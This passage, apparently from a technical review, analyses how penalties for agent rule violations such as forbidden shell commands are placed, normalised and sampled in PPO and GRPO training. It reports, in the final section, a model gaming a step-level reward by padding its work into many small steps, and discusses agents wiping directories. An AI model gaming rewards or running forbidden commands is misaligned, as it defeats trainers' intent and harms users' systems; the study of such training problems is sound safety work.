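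### How a critic can locate a violation

PPO's critic can remove much of the noise without a locator. In the 100-choice model, an exact critic's prediction changes only at the risky choice, even if the penalty arrives at the end. The prediction goes from $-0.01$ to $-1$ after a violation and to 0 otherwise. If the trainer uses only this change as the advantage, the total variance is 0.0095, the same as with a local penalty.

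PPO usually credits each step with later changes as well as its own, which brings back some of the noise. If each successive change is weighted 0.95 times as much as the one before, the harmless choices shortly before step 50 receive part of the penalty. The variance rises to 0.032, and noise equals signal at about 330 rollouts. If later changes count in full, noise equals signal at about 1,330 rollouts, as with a return-to-go penalty.

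An exact critic also penalises an earlier plan that a local penalty would miss. If the plan makes the forbidden command 99% likely, the critic's prediction falls from $-0.01$ to $-0.99$ when the agent writes the plan, and by only another 0.01 when it runs the command.

Real critics are much less accurate. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, tested PPO's critic on mathematical reasoning. They estimated the true value of each reasoning step by having the model finish the solution 256 times from that point and averaging the results. The critic's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in scores, so it was well trained by the usual measure. But when they used it to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of the solution, which suggests it may be less reliable for violations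 late in long rollouts.

A critic can explain much of the variance in scores by recognising which problems are hard, without identifying which steps help, which makes the contrast between these two results less surprising. Explained variance would be even less informative when violations are rare. If half of all rollouts succeed and 1% break the rule, the penalty accounts for about 4% of the variance in the combined score, so a critic that predicted success perfectly but ignored violations would still explain about 96%.

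Such a critic also has few violations to learn from, about 10 in a thousand rollouts, and always predicting "no violation" is right for the other 990. From those 10, it has to learn that the penalty came from the command and not from something else in the text, such as the project's name. If it always predicts 0 instead, then with a penalty at the end and a factor of 0.95, the last step gets the full penalty and the command at step 50 gets about 8% of it. Applying the penalty at step 50 would fix this but requires a locator.

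Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, train a model to predict how much longer a response will continue. They argue that giving a length penalty its own critic should reduce variance, because a general critic has to learn quality and length together, but they did not test this with reinforcement learning. The argument should apply to rule penalties too, since errors on violations would no longer be outweighed by much larger errors on task success. But every token of every response provides a training target for length, whereas information about violations comes mainly from the few rollouts that contain them.

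Showing the critic those rollouts more often can bias its predictions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the critic in general learns the wrong average if the weight on a training example depends on what happens later in the rollout. Suppose half of the rollouts with a certain plan go on to break the rule. If the trainer gives rollouts with violations 10 times the weight, the critic learns to predict a 91% chance of a violation after that plan instead of 50%. PPO would then penalise the plan too heavily and the command too lightly.

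Kazemnejad and colleagues replace the critic with fresh samples. The current policy generates several continuations from each step (9 by default), and their average score is the prediction. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 46.0% accuracy, compared with 42.8% for ordinary PPO. Each round of training took up to twice as long, but the run matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time. GRPO, which has no critic, reached only 36.4%, so PPO's critic still helped despite its flaws.

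For rare violations, the extra samples would take more computation than they save. In the 100-choice model, sampling 9 continuations from every step would reduce the number of rollouts needed for noise to equal signal from 2,600 to about 370. But each rollout would need 900 continuations averaging about half its length, equivalent to 450 full rollouts, bringing the total to the equivalent of more than 160,000 full rollouts. Training an agent also requires restoring its environment to the earlier state before each continuation, including any files the agent has deleted, while a mathematics problem only requires feeding the earlier text back in.

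### Experiments that change the placement

In the experiment closest to a rule penalty, an ablation, Li and Shi folded the rule signals into the overall score instead of attaching them to tokens. This doubled the number of episodes needed to reach a set success level. The agent worked on a four-stage file-handling task and succeeded only if it completed every stage, which it did about 8% of the time before training.

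Both versions give the agent something to learn from when every rollout in a group fails, so that cannot explain the difference. Less noise on unrelated tokens could plausibly explain it, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The rule signals included credits as well as penalties, and folding them in also removed their separate normalisation. The threshold measured task success, so the result does not show how many episodes the agent needed to stop breaking the rules. The doubling matches the factor of two from separate standardisation in the 100-choice model, probably by coincidence, because that model has no credits and a much lower violation rate.

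The exact size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate theorem-proving experiment, Li and Shi found a speed-up of 2.4 times in a single run, but a slowdown when they repeated the run with identical settings. They therefore based their claims about theorem proving on five runs per configuration.

An older experiment provides a cleaner comparison of placements. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used PPO to make GPT-2 large, already an old model, produce less toxic text. A classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 1. In the whole-response version, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text, and it arrived on the last token. In the sentence-level version, each sentence $y_j$ had its own reward,

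$$r_j = \text{tox}(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - \text{tox}(y_1, \dots, y_j),$$

which is negative if the sentence makes the text more toxic. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, and the total is minus the toxicity of the finished text plus a constant. Both versions therefore reward the same outcome and differ only in when the reward arrives. Since PPO also counts later rewards towards earlier tokens, the comparison is between a whole-response and a return-to-go penalty.

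The table shows averages over three runs. Toxicity is the highest score among four responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole-response reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

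Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence-level rewards, though this took more calls to the classifier. Whole-response training made the writing less fluent, while sentence-level training hardly changed its fluency. These perplexity results fit the derivation, in which the extra noise affects harmless choices.

The improvement is larger than the derivation would predict for such short texts. Responses had at most 48 tokens, enough for only a few sentences, which limits how much removing the penalty from later sentences can reduce noise. The critic may explain some of the difference. Wu and colleagues used a smaller version of GPT-2 for it to save memory, and a weak critic benefits more when the reward arrives close to its cause. Their results are good evidence that earlier rewards helped a small model in 2023, but little evidence about an agent with 100,000 tokens of output.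 A second experiment in the same paper, on long answers to questions, changed both the type of human feedback and its placement, so its results don't isolate the effect of either.

In newer work on code, finer placement has helped less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BoostAPR*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to fix bugs, using one reward model to score each patch and another to divide the score among the edited lines. They report that the score for the whole patch produced most of the gain in accuracy, and that dividing it by line further improved training efficiency and transfer to unfamiliar bugs. The line-level labels were noisy, which may have limited the benefit. For failed patches, 62% of the labels came directly from the trace of function calls that led to the error, and the rest came from rougher rules.

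Their method would have to change before it could handle penalties. It gives the largest share of the score to the lines that the second model considers most helpful, so if the score were negative, those lines would be penalised most. The weighting would have to give the most weight to the harmful lines instead. Gains such as *CoRT*'s average of 4.4 points also come from redistributing a mixture of credit and blame, so they are only indirect evidence about penalties.

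### The case for spreading the penalty

In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) reward specific tokens but spread penalties across the whole program. A larger model marks the tokens in each program that implement a security measure, such as a check on an array index, and each marked token earns a reward of 0.2. If the program contains a vulnerability, the trainer divides a negative reward evenly among all its tokens.

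They chose an even split because vulnerabilities often consist of missing code or an inadequate check, which is hard to attribute to any one token. They also argue that it keeps the advantages consistent in sign and size, avoiding "gradient noise and instability potentially caused by single-token negative rewards".

The method worked well overall. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter coding model on three security benchmarks. CWEval measures the share of C and C++ programs that both work and are secure, while the other two measure only security.

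| Training | CWEval | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 75.9 | 61.9 |
| Supervised training on security tasks | 32.7 | 85.9 | 68.8 |
| The same, then PPO without token-level rewards | 30.8 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| The same, then PPO with token-level rewards | 38.5 | 88.7 | 74.8 |

PPO without the token-level rewards made the model slightly worse than supervised training alone, and adding them made it better on all three benchmarks. General coding ability did not decline. But the ablation removes the located rewards and the spread-out penalty together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Quan and colleagues report no run with penalties on the vulnerable tokens, which is the comparison needed to test their argument.

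The derivation contradicts the argument that a penalty on a single token is too noisy. Suppose the trainer divides the penalty of 1 evenly over the 100 choices, giving each 0.01. The total variance falls from 0.2545 to about 0.000025, but the average push on the risky choice also shrinks by a factor of 100, so it still takes about 2,600 rollouts for the noise to fall to the size of the signal. Like a lower learning rate, the even split makes the updates smaller but no more informative. The sign doesn't affect the variance either, so if a single-token penalty were too noisy, a single-token reward of the same size and frequency would be too, yet the method relies on such rewards.

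In PPO, the even split also penalizes later tokens less. If rewards are summed without discounting, each token receives its own share of the penalty plus the shares of all later tokens. The first token of a 100-token program therefore receives the whole penalty, while the 90th receives only 11% of it, so a missing check near the end is penalized much less than one near the beginning. PPO leaves out the shares on earlier tokens because later tokens normally can't affect earlier rewards, but here they can, since the verdict depends on the complete program. Putting the whole penalty on the last token would avoid this.

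A better argument for instability is that the push on a sampled token's own logit is proportional to $1 - p$, so it shrinks as repeated rewards make the token more likely and grows as repeated penalties make it less likely. Sampling new responses limits the damage because the model rarely writes a token that has become unlikely. The risk is greater when the trainer makes many updates on the same batch, although PPO's clipping should prevent most of the damage. This is a reason to limit batch reuse, including when the penalty applies to the whole response.

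The argument about missing code is much stronger. Suppose a program needs a check on an array index, and the model could have added it in any of 20 places. The program is vulnerable only if the model leaves the check out of all 20. A local penalty on the line that uses the index would miss most of those choices. A whole-response penalty applies to all of them, and its effect on them is useful signal as well as noise.

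Some vulnerabilities, however, have a clear location. In a case study by Quan and colleagues, the task was to return −1 for an invalid array index. The model trained with ordinary PPO wrote a program that detected the invalid index but then called `exit()`, which shuts down the whole process and could let an attacker crash a service. The offending span is that one call, which a rule engine could find with a text search.

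## Training when violations are rare

A penalty acts only on violations that the model commits during training. If 0.5% of rollouts contain one, the chance of finding at least one in a group of 8 rollouts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^8 \approx 3.9\%.$$

A batch of 256 rollouts has about a 72% chance of containing at least one violation, so more than a quarter of batches contain none. Those batches provide no training signal about the rule, whether penalties are attached to responses, steps or tokens.

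| Violation rate | Groups of 8 with a violation | Batches of 256 with a violation | Violating rollouts per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | almost 100% | 12.8 |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 72% | 1.28 |
| 0.05% | 0.4% | 12% | 0.13 |

Using larger groups doesn't produce more violations unless the batch grows too. If 0.5% of rollouts violate the rule, a batch of 256 contains 1.28 violations on average, whether it is split into 32 groups of 8 or 4 groups of 64.

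### One violation in a group of eight

At this rate, 98% of the groups of 8 that contain a violation have exactly one violating rollout. Suppose all 8 rollouts fix the bug and one of them runs a forbidden command. That rollout scores $1 - \lambda$ and the other seven score 1, so the mean is $1 - \lambda/8$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sqrt{7}/8$. GRPO's advantages are then

$$A_{\text{violation}} = \frac{-7\lambda/8}{\lambda\sqrt{7}/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65, \qquad A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\lambda/8}{\lambda\sqrt{7}/8} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{7}} \approx +0.38.$$

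The penalty weight cancels, so $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 100$ produce the same update. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, get the same two numbers for one wrong answer among eight attempts at a mathematics problem. They note that the weight does have an effect if it is not much larger than the constant, often around one in a million, that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

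*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows the cancellation in actual training runs. The agents did household tasks in a text-based simulator and earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for this reward. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend. (They could exceed 2.65 because the software compared up to 200 individual steps instead of a few rollouts.) All three agents ended with a success rate of 1% or less. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of training without the extra reward. The arithmetic that made the coefficient irrelevant also applies to a rule penalty, but a penalty needn't cause a similar collapse, since Wang's agents could raise their reward by seeking out predictable situations.

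A false flag in an otherwise uniform group also produces an advantage of $-2.65$, so choosing a small $\lambda$ doesn't limit the damage from an unreliable locator. If 0.5% of rollouts break the rule and the locator wrongly flags another 0.5%, about half of these large negative advantages go to rollouts that didn't break the rule.

Under a whole-response penalty, the update also reinforces every token of the seven clean rollouts, although all they have in common is that they didn't break the rule. Bay and Yearick prove that when every score is 0 or 1, GRPO's update for a group equals the standard deviation of the scores times the difference between the average gradient of the rollouts that score 1 and that of the rollouts that score 0. Because $\lambda$ cancels, this identity also covers this group, with the clean rollouts counted as 1 and the violating one as 0. With one violation, the second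 average comes from a single rollout. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) gives the same reason for noisy GRPO updates when successes are rare. The update penalizes anything unusual about the violating rollout, such as its variable names, as much as the command that broke the rule. A local penalty puts the $-2.65$ on the offending span and leaves the clean rollouts alone.

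The penalty weight $\lambda$ still affects the advantages if the task rewards in the group differ or if the trainer doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, and with equal task rewards, the advantage is $-7\lambda/8$ for the violating response and $+\lambda/8$ for each of the others.

### When the task reward gives no signal

In the group above, the task reward alone would have produced no update, because all eight rollouts earned the same amount. Li and Shi describe when a second signal helps by splitting the variance of the scores within a group into task, process and covariance terms. For a penalty on $n$ violations, their formula becomes

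$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(R_{\text{task}}) + \lambda^2\, \mathrm{Var}(n) - 2\lambda\, \mathrm{Cov}(R_{\text{task}}, n).$$

If every rollout fails, or every rollout succeeds, the task and covariance terms are both zero. The group can still produce an update if some rollouts contain more violations than others. In the example with one violation, the remaining term is $7\lambda^2/64$. A penalty can therefore provide a training signal both early in training, when the agent fails at everything, and late in training, when it has mastered the task.

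The covariance term can work against the penalty. Take the earlier group of four in which only the rule-breaking agent fixes the bug. With $\lambda = 1$, the variance is

$$\tfrac{3}{16} + \tfrac{3}{16} - \tfrac{6}{16} = 0.$$

Suppose one of four rollouts earns a task reward of 1 but breaks the rule, and the other three earn 0 without breaking it. With $\lambda = 1$, all four score 0, so the penalty removes the only signal in the group. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rule-breaking rollout scores 0.5 and the variance is $3/64$, but the update favours that rollout. A trainer can use the decomposition to predict whether a group will produce an update, but not whether the update will discourage violations.

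Li and Shi tested whether an agent could learn without task success, using real software bugs that an 8-billion-parameter model could almost never fix. When trained on the outcome alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With penalties and credits for its conduct, it took 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Some of this increase is unsurprising, because running tests and making edits earned credit. The decline in penalised behaviours, such as repeating a command that had just failed, is better evidence of learning. The agent still fixed essentially no bugs.

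They also counted dead updates, training iterations in which every rollout failed and received the same score. On the four-stage file-handling task, 65% of updates were dead with the outcome reward alone. DAPO, which discards groups whose rollouts all score the same and samples replacements, reduced this to 54% but generated 5.6 times as many episodes as it used. Adding the process signal, a mix of penalties and credits, reduced dead updates to 8% without extra sampling.

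These counts measure how often the trainer gets no signal because *success* is rare, so they don't show how well the method handles rare violations. Li and Shi say that a penalty almost always creates variance early in training, because some rollouts in a group take the bad action while others don't. That is reasonable for an untrained agent that often breaks the rule. But at a violation rate of 0.5%, 96% of groups contain no violation, and in those groups the penalty is as uninformative as the task reward is when every rollout fails.

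Resampling doesn't solve this. A trainer who kept only groups with a violation would generate about 25 groups of 8 for each one kept, or about 200 rollouts per violation, the same as without resampling.

### Why the last violations are hardest to remove

Successful training makes its own signal weaker. Consider a single risky choice with its own logit, and leave out the division by the standard deviation. Each violation lowers the logit by nearly $\lambda$ times the learning rate, but only a share $q$ of rollouts contain one. The average push per rollout is therefore proportional to

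$$-\lambda\, q(1-q),$$

which shrinks almost in proportion to $q$. Cutting a small violation rate to a tenth always means lowering the logit by about 2.3, and so takes about the same number of violations. Each successive cut needs ten times as many rollouts to supply them. With $\lambda = 1$ and the learning rate of 0.1 from the 100-choice model, the numbers are:

| Fall in violation rate | Violations needed | Rollouts needed |
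|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 23 | about 9,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 23 | about 90,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 23 | about 900,000 |

When one response in a group of 8 violates the rule and the other seven receive equal rewards, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes each push on the policy about 2.65 times as large. This reduces all the rollout counts by that factor, but each further tenfold cut in the violation rate still takes ten times as many rollouts.

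Rarer violations also make the gradient estimate noisier relative to its signal. In the 100-choice model, halving the violation rate from 1% to 0.5% roughly doubles the number of rollouts at which noise equals signal, to about 5,200 for a whole-response penalty and 200 for a local one. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe the same difficulty for self-driving cars, which seldom encounter the dangerous events they most need to learn from. In the 2022 preprint, they argue that policy-gradient estimates have a larger variance and a smaller signal-to-noise ratio as events become rarer. In the 100-choice model, the variance falls, but the square of the signal falls faster, so the signal-to-noise ratio still gets smaller.

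The violation rate $q$ may also stop falling. Because a language model's tokens share parameters, training on other tasks can make the forbidden command more likely. Suppose this raises the command's logit by an average of 0.0001 per rollout. With $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty lowers the logit by about $0.1q$ per rollout. The two effects balance at $q = 0.1\%$, and the rate stays there. Doubling $\lambda$ would halve this rate, unless dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. In this example, the rate would rise again if the penalty were removed, even after it had been low and stable.

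A violation that the agent never commits in training gets no penalty. Li and Shi found the equivalent problem with credit for following a rule, in a task where the agent had to read an access-control file and request access before writing to a protected file. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when its prompt stated the rule, so there was nothing for the credit to reinforce. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero, but adding one demonstration of the correct sequence raised the rate to 100% on new instances. For a penalty on a forbidden command, the equivalent of a demonstration is a training situation in which the agent would run the command.

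### Prompts that provoke violations

Violation rates can differ greatly between prompts even when the average is only 0.5%. Suppose 4% of prompts lead to a violation one time in eight and the rest never do. The average is 0.5%, but a group of 8 rollouts on one of the risky prompts has a 66% chance of containing a violation. A batch of 256 rollouts drawn only from those prompts would contain about 32 violations, compared with an average of 1.28 in a batch drawn from all prompts.

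Pang and colleagues select mathematics prompts on this principle. They estimate how often the current model solves each prompt, then train on one that it solves only occasionally and one that it fails about once in eight attempts. After this training, the model solved 97.0% of the AMC23 competition problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 94.0% after training on two prompts chosen by the variance of their scores. The gain on AIME 2025 was larger but is harder to interpret because the hard training prompt came from that competition. The experiment doesn't involve rules, but it suggests that rare failures can be useful for training when the prompts produce them reliably.

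Trying 1,000 prompts 8 times each takes 8,000 rollouts and will find about 26 of the 40 risky ones. Keeping a list of the prompts that led to violations during ordinary training would take fewer extra rollouts. Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt replay*, do something similar for mathematics, reusing prompts that the model solves about half the time. The model writes new responses each time, so the rollouts always come from the current policy. Accuracy rose faster than the baseline's at first but then levelled off and matched it, which they attribute to settings that reused prompts too aggressively.

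Selecting prompts makes training optimise the violation rate on those prompts instead of the rate in normal use. A trainer who reports the rate on the selected prompts will overstate how often violations happen in normal use. The list of prompts also goes out of date as the agent learns the rule in those situations, while violations spread thinly over other prompts remain.

Trainers can also get more violations by writing new prompts that urge the agent to break the rule. These can elicit behaviour that ordinary prompts never do. But an agent that learns to refuse when a user asks it to wipe a directory may still wipe one on its own initiative while clearing disk space. Prompts that give the agent a full disk to work with produce violations closer to the one the trainer wants to prevent.

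### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes a rare event more common during training and then gives each occurrence less weight, so that the average stays correct. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, used it for events such as broken links in a telecommunications network. If an event's true probability is $\varepsilon$ and the simulator raises it to $\hat\varepsilon$, the weights are

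$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\hat\varepsilon} \ \text{ when the event happens, and } \ \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\hat\varepsilon} \ \text{ when it does not.}$$

In their network simulation, the daily probability of a failure was about 0.9%, and their algorithm eventually raised it to 15.5%. Its estimate of a fixed plan's performance converged quickly, while the standard method's estimate was still noisy and took much longer to reach the same value.

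Their method is hard to apply to rule violations because it assumes that the rare event is independent of the agent's actions and that its true probability is known, and it only evaluates a fixed policy. A violation is the agent's own action, and its probability changes with every update. *FIRE* (2022) relaxes the fixed-policy restriction by using the same weights to learn a policy for moving computing jobs between servers, but its rare events are still failures in the environment.

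The choice of prompt does fit the assumptions, because the trainer controls it and knows how often each prompt occurs. In the example above, suppose the trainer draws half of the batch from the risky 4% of prompts. Rollouts on risky prompts then get a weight of $0.04/0.5 = 0.08$, and the others get $0.96/0.5 = 1.92$. A batch contains about 16 violations with a combined weight of 1.28, so the average update is the same as with ordinary sampling. That combined weight varies much less from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of about 23% of its mean instead of 88%.

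Making the agent itself break the rule more often is harder, because a practical way of doing so, such as adding an instruction to the prompt, affects every token. If the trainer could raise only the probability of the forbidden command, from 0.5% to 50%, each violation would get a weight of 0.01. With a local penalty, noise would then equal signal after about one rollout instead of 200. But when every token's probability changes, the correct weight is the product of all the tokens' probability ratios. If the instruction moves each token's probability up or down by about 5% at random, the weight would typically differ from 1 by a factor of 5 over 1,000 tokens and by a factor of several million over 100,000, so a few rollouts would dominate the batch.

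Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) also say in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that earlier adaptive methods scale badly to long sequences of decisions. They train a sampling policy whose changes depend on the current state, and report more accurate estimates than several baselines on a control task. They aimed to measure how often a system fails, which is easier than using the failures to train it.

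Importance sampling reduces noise, but even perfect weights leave the average update unchanged, so the signal still fades as violations become rarer. The lower noise does allow a higher learning rate. Leaving out the weights would penalize each violation much more strongly, but the update would no longer follow the gradient of the expected score. If the rule has no exceptions, that bias may be acceptable on the span that breaks it.

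### Replaying stored violations

A trainer can also save violating rollouts and train on them again, which is attractive when each violation takes hundreds of rollouts to find. But PPO's clipping can make the stored rollouts useless. Suppose a forbidden command had a 30% probability when the agent ran it, and training has since lowered that to 3%. The ratio of new to old probability is 0.1, below the clipping limit of 0.8, so the command contributes no gradient. The same happens when an extra instruction provoked the violation and the trainer uses the probability with that instruction as the old probability.

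The trainer could avoid clipping by treating the stored rollout as new and setting the ratio to 1. The update against the command then no longer shrinks as the command becomes rare, which makes replay attractive. But that shrinking is also a safeguard, and without it training can keep lowering the command's probability indefinitely. With a whole-response penalty, replay also keeps penalising the same file reads and working patch. Under fresh sampling, clean rollouts normally offset these penalties, so they only add noise. Replaying violations without clean rollouts biases training against those steps. Replay is therefore much safer with a local penalty and a limit on how often each violation is replayed.

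Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, argue that naive replay suits language models poorly because their policies change quickly. Their method replays rollouts with large advantages, discards old ones and keeps the fresh rollouts in every batch. It outperformed GRPO on mathematics at three model sizes. A lone violation, with an advantage of $-2.65$, would have high priority for replay. But the method would also discard rare violations once they were old. At a violation rate of 0.05%, a buffer that held the last four batches of 256 rollouts would contain a violation only 40% of the time.

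*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prioritizes rare, extreme costs during replay, on the grounds that limits on the average cost overlook them. It reports fewer violations during training than its baselines, with competitive task performance. Prioritizing extreme cases makes sense when one violation could be catastrophic, but for a minor rule it could make the agent sacrifice more task performance than the rule is worth.

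### Separate normalisers

Standardising the penalty separately from the task reward requires no extra rollouts. If the standardised penalty has weight $w$, a single violation in a group of 8 contributes $-2.65w$ to the violating rollout's advantage, whether the other rollouts succeed or fail.

The trainer can also standardise violation counts over the whole batch. With $k$ violating rollouts among 256, each with one violation, each gets a penalty of

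$$-\sqrt{\frac{256-k}{k}},$$

which is about $-16$ for a single violation and $-7.9$ for each of four. Four violations therefore push only about twice as hard in total as one, so the signal falls more slowly than the violation rate. This works while most batches contain several violations. Once they usually contain one or none, the penalty per violation can grow no further, and the signal again falls in proportion to the rate. The cost is that one false flag can also receive $-16$, and that the size of the penalty depends on how many other violations happened to be in the batch. A fixed negative advantage on the offending span avoids both effects, but its signal fades in full.

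Most evidence on how much the normaliser matters comes from training on common outcomes. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares several versions of GRPO on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 training steps, a version without length averaging or division by the standard deviation reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. These differences were about as large as those between runs. Every version has plenty to learn from when the model gets many answers right and many wrong, so the results could be very different at a violation rate of 0.5%.

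## When harmless behaviour is suppressed along with the violation

A coding agent trained not to wipe directories may also start to run fewer tests, avoid the shell or stop deleting its own temporary files. These forms of collateral suppression can have different causes. The agent may run fewer tests because a few penalised rollouts happened to include them. It may avoid the shell because shell use sometimes leads to a violation, which lowers its expected reward. It may delete fewer temporary files because permitted and forbidden deletions depend on many of the same model parameters, so penalising forbidden deletions makes permitted ones less likely too. Collecting more rollouts per update would protect test-running, but not shell use or permitted deletions.

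### Chance

Suppose the agent runs the test suite before editing in half of its rollouts, and this has no bearing on whether it breaks the rule. In a group of 8 successful rollouts with one violation, GRPO gives the violating rollout an advantage of −2.65 and each clean one +0.38. With a whole-response penalty, the push on the testing habit is the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that include it. If the violating rollout and three clean ones ran the tests, the push is

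$$-2.65 + 3 \times 0.38 \approx -1.51.$$

If the violating rollout skipped the tests and four clean ones ran them, it is $+1.51$. The two cases are equally likely and the average over all cases is zero, but any single update can make the model much more or less likely to run the tests.

Noise pushes unrelated behaviours in both directions, so it should make about half of them more common. If nearly every harmless behaviour that a trainer measures has declined, noise is a poor explanation. Repeating the run with a different random seed is a more direct test, because a behaviour that declined by chance in one run is as likely to rise as to fall in the next.

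A habit that drifts downwards early in training can take a long time to recover. The variance of the random pushes and the average push from any task reward for the habit are both proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the habit's probability. When $p$ is 5%, both are about a fifth of their size at 50%. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduce the drift, and a local penalty avoids it.

### Steps that really do raise the risk

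Now suppose that running a shell command adds 0.1 to the expected task reward and leads to a violation 2% of the time. Running one changes the expected score by

$$0.1 - 0.02\lambda,$$

which is negative once $\lambda$ exceeds 5. As in the two-path example, a whole-response or return-to-go penalty then discourages the permitted step that comes before the violation, although 98% of shell commands lead to no violation. At $\lambda = 10$, the push against using the shell is as strong as the push in favour of it would be with no penalty. More rollouts would only estimate this push more accurately.

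The agent avoids the shell because doing so raises its score. A penalty weight of $\lambda = 10$ makes one violation as bad as losing ten completed tasks. If the trainer agrees with that trade-off, they should want the agent to avoid the shell, and otherwise they have set $\lambda$ too high.

Whether shell use disappears depends on whether the agent can learn which commands are safe. If it can, violations per command fall, and using the shell becomes worthwhile again once that rate drops below $0.1/\lambda$. For example, suppose an agent initially uses the shell in half its rollouts, with one logit for using the shell and another for choosing a forbidden command when it does. If training follows the exact gradient at $\lambda = 10$, shell use falls only to about 47% before it recovers. At $\lambda = 50$, it falls to about 30%. But if the agent can't tell which commands are forbidden, perhaps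 because that depends on something it can't see, it can reduce violations only by giving up the shell.

In that case, the agent would keep using the shell under a local penalty, and 2% of shell commands would still break the rule. A safer tool, such as one that deletes files only inside the project, may be a better solution. The agent could then earn most of the extra task reward without the risk.

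Normalisation can move the threshold of 5 without the trainer noticing. When the task rewards in a group are equal, dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$, so lowering $\lambda$ does not protect shell use. Standardising the task reward and the penalty separately over a large batch is equivalent to using a $\lambda$ of about 5 if half the rollouts succeed and 1% break the rule. If the agent then halves its shell use, violations fall to 0.5% and the equivalent $\lambda$ rises to about 7, which discourages shell use more strongly. A small decline in shell use can therefore lead to further decline unless the agent first learns to avoid the forbidden commands.

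Groups in which every rollout fails can be especially damaging. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned school mathematics with a shaping term added to the correctness reward. The trainer, DAPO, discards groups whose rollouts all score the same. When it compared total scores, the shaping term made scores differ within nearly every all-wrong group, so DAPO discarded few of them. Within 40 steps, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0% and the average response shrank from 266 tokens to 14. When DAPO compared correctness alone, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 76.3% and responses grew slightly longer.

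A rule penalty is a different kind of extra term and need not favour short answers. But when every response in a group fails the task, it too reinforces whatever the responses without violations have in common. The trainer could discard those groups, but the violations in them would then go unpenalised.

### Sparing the steps before an error

A whole-response penalty also applies to the steps before a violation, many of which had nothing to do with it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the corresponding problem in mathematics in *Save the Good Prefix*. Of the 3,000 incorrect solutions they examined, 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first error came after 34% of the steps.

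They also tested whether these correct beginnings were useful. On 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model failed in all 32 attempts but reached a right answer when it continued from at least one of the correct beginnings. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the model continued 32 times from each beginning. That allows up to 1,024 further attempts at a problem, and some of those might have succeeded even if the model had started from scratch.

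The training method uses a process reward model only to locate the first error in a solution. The model scores each step, and the first step to score below 0.8 counts as the error. Every token in a correct solution gets a reward of 1. In an incorrect solution, tokens before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The trainer averages these values within each rollout and subtracts the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

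This does not always protect the correct beginning. Suppose three solutions in a group of four are correct and earn 1, while the fourth earns 0.5 on the first 40% of its tokens and 0 on the rest. The fourth solution's average reward per token is 0.2, so the group mean is 0.8. Its correct beginning gets an advantage of $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, and the rest gets $-0.8$. Liu and colleagues therefore set negative advantages on the correct beginning to zero for the most capable of their three models. They found that the other two, base models with no instruction training, did better without this change.

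The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The middle columns show methods that use step-level information but combine it into one score for the whole response.

| Model | GRPO | Average step score added | Credit for share of correct steps | Correct beginning rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
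| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

Rewarding the correct beginning beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points, though each training step took about 1.1 times as long. Adding the step information to the response score did worse than GRPO in five of six cases. This suggests that knowing where the error occurred helped only when the trainer applied that information to the corresponding tokens, but the methods also differ in how they turn step scores into rewards.

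The model also learned to exploit the reward. Every step before the first error earned credit, so it began to split its work into many small steps, which moved more text ahead of the error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by giving no credit to the last stretch of text before the error, equal in length to the prompt. An agent that earned credit for every clean step before a violation would have a similar incentive to pad its rollouts.

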